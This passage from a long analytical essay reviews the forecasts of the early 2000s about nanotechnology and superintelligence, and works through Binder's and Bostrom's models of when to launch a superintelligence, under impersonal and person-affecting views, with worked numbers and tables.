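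Drexler later played down grey goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that a factory built from molecular machines need not contain anything that can copy itself in the open. Its parts could be fixed in place, like the machines in an ordinary factory, and would depend on supplies that do not occur in nature. They thought somebody could still build a runaway replicator on purpose, but it would be difficult and there would be little reason to try. They considered weapons a greater problem, since these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. Their argument dealt with the best-known danger but did little to weaken the case for a deadline, which rested mainly on war.

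Engineers in the 2020s can do some work atom by atom. Zyvex Labs, which grew out of the company Yudkowsky had worried about, sells an instrument that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with the tip of a scanning microscope. Physicists use similar methods to place single phosphorus atoms for experimental quantum computers. The work is slow and largely limited to making patterns on a surface. No such instrument can build a copy of itself, and none is close to being a general-purpose assembler.

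### AI went ahead by another route

Assemblers remained theoretical while AI advanced quickly. As of late 2026, general-purpose AI systems can hold a conversation, write software and carry out parts of scientific research. The companies that make them also use them to help develop their successors, which is part of what a seed AI was supposed to do. But people still direct that research, and no system has improved itself from below human level to far beyond it without human help.

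In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky correctly predicted that AI would be easier to speed up than rival technologies and that useful early products would help pay for later ones. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, from about the same time as the institute's other essay, similarly predicted that investment would grow as AI systems became more useful and that cheaper computers would let many more people experiment. This is roughly what happened. People will pay for a half-finished AI that can translate a letter or find a bug, but few would buy a half-finished molecular assembler.

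He was wrong about how AI would be built. He thought that a seed AI would need "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding", and denied that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. The systems of the 2020s get most of their abilities from neural networks trained on huge collections of text and other data, and they improved greatly as companies gave them more computing power. Programmers contributed important ideas, but they did not write the parts of a mind one by one, as he had planned to do for Elisson.

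By about 2009, Foresight's essays had reversed the order his plan depended on. One guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that. The other said that a major, well-funded effort might produce a few limited nanomachines in ten years, but that no such effort would happen, so 2030 or even 2040 was a better estimate. It compared this to trying to land on the Moon without the Apollo programme. Foresight had good reason to want nanotechnology to come first, so these guesses are more credible than the same guesses from an AI laboratory would have been.

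### Whether forecasters expect AI in their own lifetimes

People often suspect that such forecasters predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, made this a "law" in 2007 and named it after the researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. The Maes-Garreau law holds that forecasters expect AI towards the end of their own lives.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, so Vinge's 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, and the stated year if a forecaster gave one with a 50% chance.

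Fifty-five of the predictions came from forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated. Of these, 12 (22%) put the arrival of AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between AI and death were spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would fall within a ten-year window by chance. The small excess over chance does not support a law that forecasters predict AI near the end of their own lives.

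The test does not rule out a looser version of the suspicion, that people expect AI to arrive at some point before they die. A young forecaster who expects AI in ten years counts against the Maes-Garreau law, even though he also expects AI to save him. Yudkowsky was 19 when he gave 2020 as his realistic date, and by his own estimates nanowar, rather than old age, threatened to kill him first.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the predictions they classified, 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, which is unsurprising if almost none of them ever learns whether a forecast was right.

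The comparison between experts and others was mistaken. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), the AI researcher Katja Grace showed that the column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasters. Among those working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but the people most committed to building such a machine seem to have expected it soonest. The test of the Maes-Garreau law used the forecasters' ages, so the error does not affect it.

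Published predictions may also be more optimistic than most researchers are, because someone who expects nothing for fifty years has little reason to write about it. Armstrong admits in *AI timeline predictions* that the list is necessarily incomplete. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) cites a 1973 survey by the British computer scientist Donald Michie, in which almost everyone correctly thought that computers with human-level intelligence were more than twenty years away.

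The forecasts behind the deadline argument fit the usual pattern. Drexler's forecast of 2015 was 20 years ahead when *Wired* quoted it in 1995. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2021 was 25 years ahead in 1996, and his forecast of 2020 was 21 years ahead in 1999. His realistic dates for nanowar and AI in 1999 were five years apart, but two forecasts of the same event in the database often differ by 50 years. A five-year gap is therefore far too small to show which event will come first.

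Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress by insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody knows when someone will have a missing idea. Yudkowsky's most optimistic date relied on insight. In January 2001 he explained to the Extropian list why he had moved the Singularity so much closer, to about 2008. He had once imagined the whole human race networking its computers to build a seed AI, but then, he wrote, he "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary machines. Samantha Atkins, another member, asked where he had written this up and where the plans for funding and staff were. A forecaster who thinks he has already had the decisive idea will give an early date, and nobody else can check it until he has built the machine.

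### What the missed dates prove

Yudkowsky's deadline was wrong. Nanotechnology did not arrive by 2010, so AI was not needed by then to protect anyone from it. His argument about what would happen after nanotechnology was invented has not been tested, because nobody has built an assembler. A world with a hundred owners of nanoweapons might be as unstable as he feared.

They also do not refute the conditional claim that a high background risk is a good reason for speed if a superintelligence would remove that risk without being equally dangerous. Someone can give up the date and keep this claim, as Foresight's essay did. It put nanotechnology a decade after AI and still compared humanity to children lost in a forest full of wolves. It argued that most new technologies would be like giving the children guns, but that with AI there was the option of giving them "an adult". This argument doesn't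 depend on when nanotechnology arrives, but it does assume that the AI would behave like a good parent, and the passing of 2010 and 2015 is no evidence about that.

Humanity's survival is evidence against the danger Yudkowsky described, but it does not show that the danger was small all along. Suppose that in 1999 a reader thought there was a 50% chance that Yudkowsky was right that humanity had only a 30% chance of surviving the next fifteen years, and that there was no danger if he was wrong. Once humanity had survived those years, the chance that he was right would fall, by Bayes' rule, from 50% to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.50), or about 23%.

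But if Yudkowsky had been right and humanity had died out, nobody would be left to do this calculation, so anyone who does it will find that humanity survived, however great the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. On a strict version of the argument, the reader should stay at 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether that is correct, but even without the objection, a 23% chance of having lived through such a danger would not be reassuring.

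The absence of assemblers is much better evidence, because anyone can look at what the laboratories have built. If assemblers always led to extinction, survivors would never find one, but this would not explain why the field is so far from building them. If Yudkowsky had been right about the pace of the work and humanity had merely been lucky to avoid a war, survivors should see a field close to success, with crude assemblers or at least most of their parts. Instead, most researchers have left the field for other work, and its basic chemistry is still in dispute.

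The plan therefore looks worse in hindsight than an ordinary forecasting error. If it had worked, a small group would have launched a superintelligence by 2010, on the assumption that greater minds are good or, later, that the group had learned how to make them good. Humanity would have taken the full risk of the transition to escape a danger that did not exist for at least the next sixteen years. Yudkowsky could not have known this in 2000, though he did know that his dates were guesses.

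Comparing separate dates for AI and nanotechnology also hid the possibility that one would speed up the other. Foresight's *Singularity, part 4* predicted that AI engineers would shorten the time between the first nanomachines in a laboratory and their use in the world. If so, nanotechnology is more a likely product of AI than a rival to it, and hurrying AI also brings the danger of nanowar closer. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether the AI that makes assemblers possible can also control what people do with them.

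## Speed against safety when future generations count

Nick Bostrom thought early AI could make people safer even if it brought nanotechnology closer. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he expected destructive replicators to be easier to build than defences against them, which would leave a period when the weapons existed and the defences did not. A superintelligence would shorten this period by speeding up nanotechnology as a whole, including the defences. This was one of his reasons for writing that "getting superintelligence early is desirable".

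The paper brought the fears discussed on the mailing lists into an academic journal. Bostrom had presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute meeting in April 2001, and he thanked Joy, Hanson, Freitas, Gubrud and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments or discussions. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it might become. In his rough ranking of sudden disasters, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though he didn't specify a period.

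### Choosing the order of technologies

Joy had wanted to give up the most dangerous research. Bostrom thought that somebody would break any ban on a technology with large commercial uses, and that with self-copying machines a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could still influence how fast each technology arrived, and perhaps which came first. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term, but not the idea, to Bostrom's paper. Drexler had already wanted defences to come first in his work of 1986.

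In biotechnology, the principle favours vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors over anything that helps make weapons. In nanotechnology, it requires defences to be in place before many independent powers can attack. If a laboratory built an assembler before anyone had such defences, Bostrom wanted governments to limit the uses of assemblers temporarily, monitor everyone who had one, and as a last resort use force against countries that refused to take part.

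Superintelligence is difficult to classify because it is both a danger and a possible protection. Bostrom put it among the technologies to speed up because it could reduce many other dangers, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. The main exception he allowed was that it might be better to have nanotechnology first if uploads were the safer route to superintelligence, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

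The next year, Bostrom (2003) set out the argument about order more fully in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology, so humanity has to survive only one danger. For example, if the risk is 30% from nanotechnology and 20% from superintelligence, humanity's chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% in the first order and 80% in the second. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

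His two conditions can conflict. If rushing to be first raised the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 45%, humanity's chance of survival would fall to 55%, slightly worse than with nanotechnology first. People who must face a danger eventually need not face it now, just as a patient who will need an operation one day should not have it before the surgeon has learned how to do it.

### Astronomical waste

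Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, begins like an argument for extreme haste. Most of the energy that stars radiate goes unused. A civilisation that had settled other star systems could use it to support people, so each year of delay in settling them prevents all the lives that people could have lived there that year.

The more cautious of Bostrom's two estimates assumes biological humans. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star can support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster has room for 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for a century, a century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives, which he rounds to 10¹⁴.

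His larger estimate assumes that computers can run human minds. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he assumes a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. By the same division, about 10²⁹ lives are lost with each second of delay.

About 1.7 people die on Earth every second, so the actual death toll is tiny next to either estimate. But estimates this large are a reason to put safety before speed, because a disaster that prevents settlement loses far more than a delay does. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years of settled space. Bostrom therefore wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

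Population size cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies both the years lost to delay and the years lost to extinction, so only the length of time matters. A ten-year delay uses up one hundred-millionth of the billion years, so a ten-year precaution would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by more than about one in a hundred million, as long as humanity was in no other danger in the meantime. Bostrom (2026) still concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, on the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

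In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom used "waste" to mean the loss from settling space late. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, later writers usually mean the loss from never settling it, for example because an asteroid has killed everyone.

The two 2003 papers are consistent because the speed Bostrom recommended in one was itself a safety measure. On the impersonal view, a delay is bad almost entirely because something other than AI may destroy humanity in the meantime. If that danger is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. That loss is a million times as large as the loss from settling the stars ten years later.

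### Background risk and transition risk

Bostrom later called the danger of waiting a "state risk", because it comes from being in a vulnerable state and grows with the time spent there. An asteroid, for instance, is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Building a superintelligence, by contrast, carries a transition risk, which people take once and which does not grow merely because time passes.

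If all risk were background risk, it would be safest to hurry. If technology has to pass through a stage in which the danger is 1% a year, the total risk is about 26% if the stage lasts thirty years and about 14% if it lasts fifteen. This reasoning fails for a transition, where hurrying can make the single dangerous step riskier. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) therefore analyses the two kinds of risk separately.

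In 2021 Damon Binder, a physicist, published a simple model of the trade-off, which Bostrom lists among earlier work on the timing of superintelligence. Let *h* be the background hazard, meaning the yearly risk of extinction while there is no superintelligence. If *h* stays the same, the chance that humanity survives for *t* years is exp(−*ht*), where exp is the exponential function. Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that a superintelligence launched at time *t* destroys humanity. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so:

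chance of a good outcome = exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))

Suppose that safety research reduces *P* at a rate *r* per year. With *r* at 10%, a risk of 20% falls to about 18% after one year and 16% after two. To find the best launch date, differentiate the chance of a good outcome with respect to *t*:

rate of change = exp(−*ht*) × (*rP* − *h*(1 − *P*))

The term *rP* is the benefit of waiting a little longer, namely the reduction in AI risk. The term *h*(1 − *P*) is the cost, the chance that some other disaster happens first and destroys a future that the launch would have secured. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit is greater. The two are equal when *rP* = *h*(1 − *P*), which rearranges to:

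*P* = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

The builders should launch when AI risk has fallen to this level, or immediately if it is already lower. If it starts higher, they should wait for (1/*r*) × ln(*P*(0) × (*h* + *r*) / *h*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The table applies the formula to an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year. Launching immediately gives an 80% chance of a good outcome in every row.

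| Background hazard per year | Launch when AI risk is at or below | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | None | 80% |
| 6% | 37.5% | None | 80% |

With an annual hazard of 0.1%, waiting thirty years removes nearly all of the AI risk, and humanity has about a 3% chance of not surviving the wait. With an annual hazard of 6%, the same wait would leave humanity with a 16% chance of survival. Waiting even one year would reduce its chance of survival from 80% to 77%.

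The model also helps explain why competitors may launch too early. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war might reasonably put its risk at 1% a year, while humanity as a whole faces 0.1%. It would then accept an AI risk of 9%, although the rest of the world would be better off if it waited for the risk to fall to 1%.

### What the early estimate implied

In 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance. If that was the chance of surviving the twenty or so years until his realistic date for AI, it implies a hazard of about 6% a year, or 8% a year if the period was fifteen years. With an AI risk of 20%, an immediate launch is best under the formula. So someone who cared only about future generations and took the danger from AI seriously could still have reached Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the early case for haste followed from his estimate of the background danger.

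A somewhat less extreme estimate would have supported the same conclusion. In the table, waiting stops being worthwhile at a hazard of 2.5% a year, which leaves about a 61% chance of surviving for twenty years. If the AI risk was 20%, anyone who expected a higher hazard than 2.5% should have launched as soon as possible.

But the 30% chance of survival may have accounted for the risk from AI, since Yudkowsky was no longer sure that a superintelligence would spare people. Suppose that half of superintelligences would have destroyed humanity. A 30% chance overall then implies a 60% chance of surviving until the launch, and the background hazard over twenty years falls to about 2.6% a year. If research could have reduced the 50% AI risk by 10% a year, waiting about nine years would have been best. The 30% estimate can therefore support either haste or delay, depending on how much of the danger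 came from AI.

In this model, Yudkowsky's "hidden variable" of 1999 means that *r* is zero, so the launch threshold is *h* / *h*, or 100%. Any background hazard therefore justifies launching immediately, however dangerous the AI is. Once the Singularity Institute decided that careful design could make an AI friendly, *r* was no longer zero and the size of the hazard began to matter.

### How much depends on guesses

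Nobody has measured *h*. There are records of asteroid impacts but none of nanowars. The table's advice changes from an immediate launch to a thirty-year wait as *h* falls from 2.5% to 0.1%, and either value is defensible. The essay *Differential technological development* faced the same problem in a rough calculation based on survey answers. It found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, but that changing a few parameters, all very difficult to estimate, could reverse the result.

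In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom replies that people have to act on their best current estimate because they have nothing else to act on. This is right up to a point, since someone who refuses to estimate *h* still has to launch or wait, and either choice makes sense only for some values of *h*. The calculation can also include uncertainty about *h*. If a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that *h* is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 6%, averaging the two outcomes for each launch date, with the same AI risk as before, gives a best wait of about 19 years. At even odds, the best choice is to launch immediately. But if two reasonable people can hold these two opinions, they mostly learn from the calculation what they disagree about.

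A few people have looked for indirect evidence about the background risk, *h*. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that by then he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. Kenzi Amodei objected there that Bostrom was assuming a low background risk. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be almost impossible to get past. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something is likely to stop us too. She thought it was probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. The danger would then come from something else, possibly before AI, and *h* would be higher than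 Bostrom assumed.

A commenter pointed out a weakness in the argument, which is that an AI could destroy its makers and then never spread into space. Bostrom had also considered the missing aliens in 2002, and noted that the difficult step may be behind us. The first living cells and the first complex ones, for example, may have been extraordinarily unlikely. In that case an empty sky is no evidence of danger ahead. The argument gives some reason to raise *h*, but no way to choose between 0.1% and 6% a year.

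### Whether waiting makes AI safer

The recommended thirty-year wait assumes that AI risk falls by a tenth every year, which isn't guaranteed. Researchers may be unable to learn much about controlling a superintelligence until they can study something close to one, or they may spend the extra years making AI more powerful. Delay can also increase the risk. As computers become cheaper, builders can rely more on brute force and less on understanding what they have made, and small, careless groups can afford to join in. The guide to Bostrom's book lists these among his reasons for thinking that more hardware is probably dangerous.

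With *h* at 0.1% and an initial AI risk of 20%, the best wait is 30 years if *r* is 10% and 79 years if *r* is 1%, because slower research takes longer to make the launch acceptably safe. But if *r* is 0.4% or less, it is best to launch immediately, because each year of waiting then adds more background risk than the AI risk it removes.

But *r* also depends on what people do. With *r* at 1%, choosing the best launch date instead of launching immediately raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 84%. Raising *r* to 10% would bring it to 96%. In this example, speeding up safety research is more useful than choosing the perfect date. Doing so is differential technological development applied within AI. It is also the best reply to people who say that waiting achieves nothing, since they usually describe a wait in which nobody does safety research.

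Another assumption in the model is that only a superintelligence can end the background risk. If *h* stays constant and nobody ever launches, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so even a launch with a 99% chance of disaster is better than never launching. The assumption is too pessimistic if people can lower *h* in other ways, such as treaties, better defences or AI systems less general than a superintelligence. A long wait would then look better than the formula suggests. At 6% a year, however, such measures would have to work quickly, because humanity would have only a 55% chance of surviving the first ten years.

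### The weight of possible people

Some people reject the impersonal view. Someone who is never born does not miss anything, so it seems strange to count 10¹⁴ such people as a loss every second and let that loss determine when to build a machine that may kill everyone now alive. One reply is that possible people need not count for much to outweigh the living. *Astronomical Waste* implies about 10³⁰ possible lives, assuming 10²³ people at a time for a billion years and lives of a century. If each counts for a millionth as much as a living person, together they still outweigh the eight billion people alive today by more than a hundred trillion to one.

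This reply proves too much, because a number so large that dividing it by a million hardly matters would also justify great sacrifices for a tiny chance of affecting the distant future. Many people take that as a reason to distrust the whole method. A better reply is that the case for caution does not need such numbers. Even if only the next ten thousand years matter, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a century of delay, and in the first row of the table a thirty-year wait raises it by sixteen points.

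The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection. He accepts that future people count but doubts that there will be so many of them. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, a high risk that continues century after century greatly reduces the expected value of the future, so preventing one disaster may only leave people exposed to the next. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all the risk from this century would raise that to five, so each percentage point added to the chance of survival would be worth about five years of civilisation instead of ten million.

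The usual answer is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and may be safe afterwards. Even a small chance of this restores most of the argument. If people who survive the present dangers have a 1% chance of a billion safe years, their expected future is ten million years long, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds a hundred thousand expected years. The early advocates of haste expected a superintelligence to make the future that safe, so anyone who uses the vast future as a reason to delay superintelligence may also be relying on superintelligence to make that future possible.

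Bostrom saw in 2002 that the balance between speed and safety could depend on whose lives count. He wrote that existential risks do not yet cause suffering in any living creature. But he added in a footnote that if much of the future's value depends on its including the people alive now, the deaths of 150,000 people a day are already part of a disaster that may be existential.

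## Speed against safety when only living people count

On the person-affecting view, those daily deaths matter far more, because only people alive now count. Extinction is still terrible because it would kill everyone living at the time, but not because it would prevent future people from being born. There is therefore no longer a case for accepting a delay of millions of years in return for a little more safety. Delay is also worse on this view, since nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless something changes, and children born in the meantime do not make up for those deaths.

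Bostrom had conceded much of this in "Astronomical Waste" in 2003. If nobody then alive would live to see humanity settle space, he reasoned, extinction would take about forty years from each of six billion people, a loss he thought comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought technological forecasts were too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of a breakthrough in their own lifetime below about 1%, and anyone who lived to benefit from one might live for an extremely long time. Somebody who cared only about people already alive would therefore want technology to advance fast enough to keep them alive, and would have to weigh the risk that they would die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all.

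In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the person-affecting view gives people more reason to rush ahead with dangerous technologies, especially those that could extend life or bring the intelligence explosion sooner. He thought faster computer hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term future but probably good for people already alive, because he judged that their better chance of living to see a superintelligence outweighed the added risk.

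### How much safety a year must buy

Suppose that a superintelligence launched today has an 80% chance of saving everyone alive and a 20% chance of killing them all. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion now living. Let *s* be the present chance of success, *d* the share of living people who die in a year, and *g* the amount by which a year of safety work raises the chance of success. An immediate launch saves a share *s* of the living on average, and a launch next year saves (1 − *d*) × (*s* + *g*). The two are equal when:

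*g* = *s* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

With *s* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.0076, *g* is 0.0061, or about 0.6 percentage points. Waiting a year therefore saves more of the people now alive if it raises the chance of success from 80% to more than 80.6%. An immediate launch would save, on average, 80% of the people who would die during that year, or about 50 million. Each percentage point added to the chance of success saves an average of 82 million, so a gain of about 0.6 points offsets that loss.

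This is a small requirement, since a year's research has to remove only about 3% of the AI risk. It is smaller still if AI is more dangerous. If the chance of success is 30%, the year has to raise it by only 0.23 percentage points, because most of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. The mortality argument is strongest when AI is nearly safe. At a 99% chance of success, a year has to remove about three quarters of the remaining risk, and once the risk is below 0.76%, more people would die during the year than the research would save, even if it removed all the risk.

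On the impersonal view, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the same calculation gives a hurdle of 0.08 points. At that hazard, counting only the living makes the hurdle for a year of waiting about eight times as high. Waiting could still be worthwhile, because a year of serious safety research could plausibly reduce the risk by more than 3%.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence treats the person-affecting case in much more detail. It responds to people who wanted to pause or ban the development of advanced AI, including Yudkowsky. In 2001, Yudkowsky had cited the daily death toll as a reason for the Singularity, but in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wanted a global ban. Bostrom replied that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

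Critics of AI development had compared it to Russian roulette, which offers the player nothing he did not already have. Bostrom compared it instead to heart surgery. Without an operation, a patient with advanced heart disease may live for some months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation may kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. He may also do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, if he lives long enough.

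Bostrom began with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. He put the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30. A successful superintelligence, he assumed, would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when:

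(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If the superintelligence left ageing untreated and added only twenty years to the average life, it would fall to 33%.

The limit is also so high because the alternative is never building a superintelligence, which few of Bostrom's opponents proposed. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to favour building one eventually, after a very long delay. For people now alive, launching with a 90% risk may be better than never launching, but launching twenty years later with a 10% risk would be much better than either.

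### When to launch

Bostrom's second model therefore allows a delay. People die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one, while safety research reduces the AI risk at a rate *r*. Expected remaining life is the time people live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of living until the launch and the chance that it succeeds. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the level of AI risk at which the living should want a launch:

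*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

This is almost the rule for the impersonal view, *h* / (*h* + *r*), with humanity's chance of extinction replaced by each person's chance of dying. The small correction, *m*₁, appears because a year spent waiting is also a year of life. A commenter objected that anyone who ran the model again a year later would get the same advice to wait, and so would never launch. The objection is mistaken because the AI risk will have fallen by then, while the level of risk at which to launch will be the same.

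The table gives some of the waiting times that Bostrom found to be best. The third column counts only years of life. The fourth discounts each future year by 3%. The fifth adds the assumption that life after the launch is twice as good, and the last adds the assumption that extra years are worth less to people who already have many.

| AI risk now | Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
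|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and often, as on the impersonal view, when it is very slow. The longest waits come from high risks and slow but useful progress. (A commenter who reprogrammed the model found a misprint among the original values. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, where Bostrom's table has 14.)

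Discounting future years greatly lowers the acceptable risk, because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, a remaining life of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and an ordinary one about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%. It rises to about 72% if life after the launch is twice as good. The 97% figure assumes no discounting, so it applies only to someone who values a year of life in the thirty-first century as much as next year.

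Making life after the launch even better has a limited effect on the best time to launch. Once that life is long or good enough, people who wait mainly lose some chance of living to see it, while gaining a better chance that it goes well. Making that life a thousand times better increases both the loss and the gain. Bostrom therefore found that no improvement in quality, however large, makes an immediate launch best in every case.

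### The death rate in the model

The waiting times depend on *m*₀, which Bostrom's first appendix sets at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. That rate gives the correct average of 40 remaining years, but it is more than three times the 0.76% of people who actually die each year. The world's population is young, so most of its deaths are decades away, but a constant rate makes many of them happen sooner. In the model, 22% of the people now alive die within ten years, compared with about 7% at the present rate, or a little more as the population ages.

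This matters most for short waits. In the second row of the table, a year of research reduces the AI risk by two percentage points, from 20% to 18%. At a death rate of 2.5%, a year's wait has to reduce the risk by about two points to be worthwhile, so the best wait is only eight months. At the actual death rate of 0.76%, it has to reduce the risk by only 0.6 points. Using this rate in Bostrom's formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to 6% and lengthens the best wait to about eleven years. The death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but even if it reaches 1% by launch, the best wait is almost nine years.

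Some of Bostrom's advice still holds after the change. With an AI risk of 5% that falls by a tenth each year, the living should still want an immediate launch. For waits of many decades, the error shrinks and eventually reverses, because a constant annual death rate of 2.5% would leave 8% of people alive after another century. But if the AI risk is in the range many people would give, perhaps 10% to 50%, the model makes haste look considerably better for the living than it is.

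An average also hides large differences between people. If AI risk again falls by a tenth each year, the formula implies that an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year should accept a launch at a risk of about 32%. A 60-year-old with a 1% chance of dying should accept about 8%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the superintelligence is supposed to provide, so on length of life alone they have no reason to accept any risk while research is still reducing it.

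Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch. If policy gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, as many theories of justice require, it should therefore favour speed. This conclusion depends partly on how much further life is worth to someone who has already lived a long time. Bostrom rejects the view that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those patients clearly valued being alive, but their answers also imply that excellent health would make a year of life at most about 9% better for them. That is hard to reconcile with a model in which life after the launch is twice as good.

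### Fast to capability, then a pause

In the models so far, someone could launch a superintelligence at any time. Bostrom then divided the wait into the years until anyone can build such a system and a deliberate pause between building it and putting it into general use. He expected safety research to go much faster during the pause, because researchers could test the actual system and use its abilities in their work.

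In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk that launching it kills everyone falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, pausing before launch lowers the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk is 50% today, it falls to about 39% by the time the system exists and to 20% after a pause of 1.3 years, which is the best length of pause for people now living.

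The scenario also explains why Bostrom, who summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", wanted to reach the pause quickly. If the risk starts at 20% and developers spend five years on ordinary development, followed by the best pause of about nine months, they launch after almost six years with a 9% risk. If they could build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years, they could launch more than four years earlier with a risk of about 10%.

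The advice therefore depends on the burst of progress after the system exists. If testing the finished system taught researchers little, or if the system became dangerous while they were still testing it, hurrying would lose years of research for nothing. The best length for the pause also depends on the 2.5% death rate. When Bostrom lowered the rate during the pause to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause for someone starting at a 50% risk rose from 1.3 years to 6.3. The actual death rate lies between the two, so the best pause is probably between 1.3 and 6.3 years.

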